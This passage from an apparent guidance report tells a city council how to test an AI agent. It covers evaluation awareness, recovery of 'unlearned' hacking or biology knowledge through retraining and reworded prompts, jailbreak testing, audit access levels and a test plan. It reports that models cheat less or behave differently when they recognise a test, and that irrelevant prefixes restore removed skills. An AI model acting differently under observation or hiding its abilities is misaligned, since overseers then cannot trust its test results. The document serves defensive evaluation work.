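Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that added a line telling the model it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test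 made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

Developers' own reports don't settle the matter. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of its samples, and in 50.6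 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Most of this research concerns how models choose to behave, so it may not apply to tests of skill. The council can still reduce the risk with little effort if the tester sends requests through the clerk's screen, mixes them with ordinary invoices, and never mentions a test or its purpose. After launch, the council can check whether the notes the agent writes in daily use resemble those it wrote during the test.

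### Testing an ability that a supplier has removed

Suppose the council runs a model on its own server, and the supplier says it has removed the model's hacking skill. The tester needs a copy of the model from before the removal, because a low score on a hacking test doesn't by itself show whether the model ever had the skill.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but a model can fail them for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. After treatment with RMU, one model answered with a valid letter only 40 per cent of the time. The researchers scored its invalid answers as guesses, so its overall score was about 30 per cent, although about 40 per cent of its valid answers were right. The council's tester should add open-ended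 tasks, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw on a test machine, and check whether the program works.

The tester should then change the wording of the questions. Jang and colleagues turned them into conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them. A model treated with a method called ELM normally scored about 30 per cent, but it scored 57.3 per cent when irrelevant Hindi text preceded each question. The original model scored 66.5 per cent, so adding the Hindi text reversed about three-quarters of the apparent loss, even though the text contained none of the missing biology. Models treated with the other methods showed no comparable rise, though several of those methods had damaged the models' general abilities.

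RMU withstood all these changes of wording. But as the previous section described, retraining another model treated with RMU restored most of its cyber knowledge. A model that passes the prompt tests therefore still needs a relearning test:

1. Collect several hundred facts that the original model knew and the supplier says it has removed.
2. Split them at random into two sets, and check that nobody could work out the second set from the first.
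3. Retrain the altered model on the first set, trying several training speeds and durations.
4. Test it on the second set and keep the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a similar model that never had the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger used this kind of split in 2024, so that a good score could not come from facts the model had learned during the test. The share of the lost knowledge that returned is

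(score after retraining − score after removal) / (score before removal − score after removal).

A result of 0 means none of the ability came back, and 1 means all of it did. The untaught model in step 5 shows how much of a rise is due to ordinary learning, such as getting used to the style of the questions.

The second set has to be large, because a model that guesses on 33 four-option questions could easily score 15 percentage points above or below 25 per cent. With 400 questions, the margin is about 4 points. The report should also state how much text and computing the tester used, because a model that resists an hour of retraining may not resist a week of it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the standard unlearning benchmarks detect suppression well but cannot certify that knowledge is gone when an attacker can retrain the model.

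### What each level of access allows

The strength of a tester's conclusion depends on what the supplier lets the tester do. In *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets the tester send inputs and read outputs.

| Access | What it adds | What a clean result supports | What the tester may have missed |
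|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through the buyer's account | Prompts, attachments and translations | The product gave no forbidden help in these attempts | A skill behind a refusal or filter |
| Questions to an unfiltered version, with its written reasoning | Signs that the model recognised the test or held back | The model did not show the skill when asked | A skill that needs a better prompt, or reasoning the model didn't write down |
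| Fine-tuning on the supplier's servers | Worked examples and relearning tests | The skill did not appear after a stated amount of training | A skill that needs better examples or longer training |
| The weights | Unlimited retraining and inspection of activations | The skill did not appear under a much wider range of attacks | A skill that none of the methods could reach |

Even with full access to a model, a tester cannot determine what it knows by inspection alone. In the auditing game, detectors trained on the models' activations gave better evidence than the transcripts did, but they gave false alarms when an honest model used double negatives. Similar detectors found nothing useful in the model that Jang and colleagues treated with RMU, even though retraining can undo RMU. A tester who has the weights should therefore retrain the model as well as inspect it.

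A buyer should give the tester the same access that the expected attacker would have. The attacker in R3 can use only the clerk's screen and the invoices, so a tester with the council's account can answer most of part (b). If the weights are on the council's server, where an intruder could reach them, the tester needs them too. The tester also needs the weights if the supplier claims that the skill is missing, because a tester can't distinguish a missing skill from a filtered one by asking questions alone.

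### Who can test, and when a result expires

Few councils employ anyone who can run a relearning test. Government institutes such as AISI mostly work with developers to test new models and are unlikely to test a system for a city council. The council can hire a testing company, but it should choose the company itself and receive the full results directly, even if the supplier pays.

Councils that buy the same product can also share the testing. If ten of them each run 300 different requests of one kind and none succeeds, the combined limit is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This works only if all ten use the same model, filters and settings.

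Published tests by outside organisations are useful if the buyer reads the test conditions. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and could see its written reasoning on two of those days. OpenAI describes that version as representative. A buyer should find out whether the released version differed, whether the filters were on, and whether the developer has since revised the results. OpenAI published its system card for the model on 3 September 2026 and corrected or expanded parts of it by the end of the month.

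Some of the simpler testing needs no specialist. Data analysts from another department could play the part of R3's attacker.

A clean test result on an access limit usually stays valid until something in the system changes, but one on a skill can go out of date even if nothing changes, because people keep finding better prompts, tools and training methods. Resistance to old attacks is also weak evidence of resistance to new ones. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from software it had instructed to defeat earlier models, which helps explain why those models did worse on it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker it had not used in the model's training.

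There is no agreed standard for how long a capability result should remain valid. Six months would be a sensible maximum for the council, with an earlier retest if someone publishes a new jailbreak for the model or a better way to recover removed skills. Any change that voids R3 also invalidates the result immediately.

### A test plan for R3

Part (a) of R3 depends on the harness, so the tester can check it without the model by sending text straight to the harness. The rest of the plan applies only if the council wants free-text notes.

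The council first needs to know that its markers, the people or software that grade the notes, would recognise a success. If they miss one success in ten, 300 attempts with no success found support a limit of only 1.1 per cent. The plan therefore uses 330 attempts of each kind, which allows for that many misses. The specialists who look for a missing skill should likewise first try to find the ability in a password-locked model. If they can't find a skill they know is there, their failure to find one that may be absent is little evidence that it is.

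| Step | What the tester does | Pass mark | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the system | Notes the model, harness, filters, account, seller and date | Everything matches the contract | Testing does not start |
| 2. Test part (a) | Sends the harness free text, code and one valid draft | Only the valid draft gets through | The agent stays off |
| 3. Check the markers | Hides 50 forbidden notes among ordinary ones | The markers find all 50 | The council replaces the markers |
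| 4. Run prepared requests | Makes 330 different requests for each of three things: program code, break-in instructions, and help in turning an attached manual into either | No successes | Free-text notes stay off |
| 5. Try published jailbreaks | Uses each one with ten different requests, some in other languages | No successes | Free-text notes stay off |
| 6. Search freely | Gives two people who fit R3's description £1,000 each and three weeks | No successes | Free-text notes stay off |
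| 7. Test a claimed absence | Has specialists try worked examples, manuals, a test machine and a relearning test | The skill stays absent, and the altered model relearns no faster than one that never had it | The supplier withdraws the claim and relies on its filter |

Published jailbreaks are tested in a separate step because the results of ten requests that use the same trick are closely correlated. Adding them to the 330 requests would make the batch look like stronger evidence than it is.

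After the supplier repairs a fault found in step 4, 5 or 6, the tester should write new requests for the repeat test. The old requests are still worth running to check that the repair works and that later updates don't undo it.
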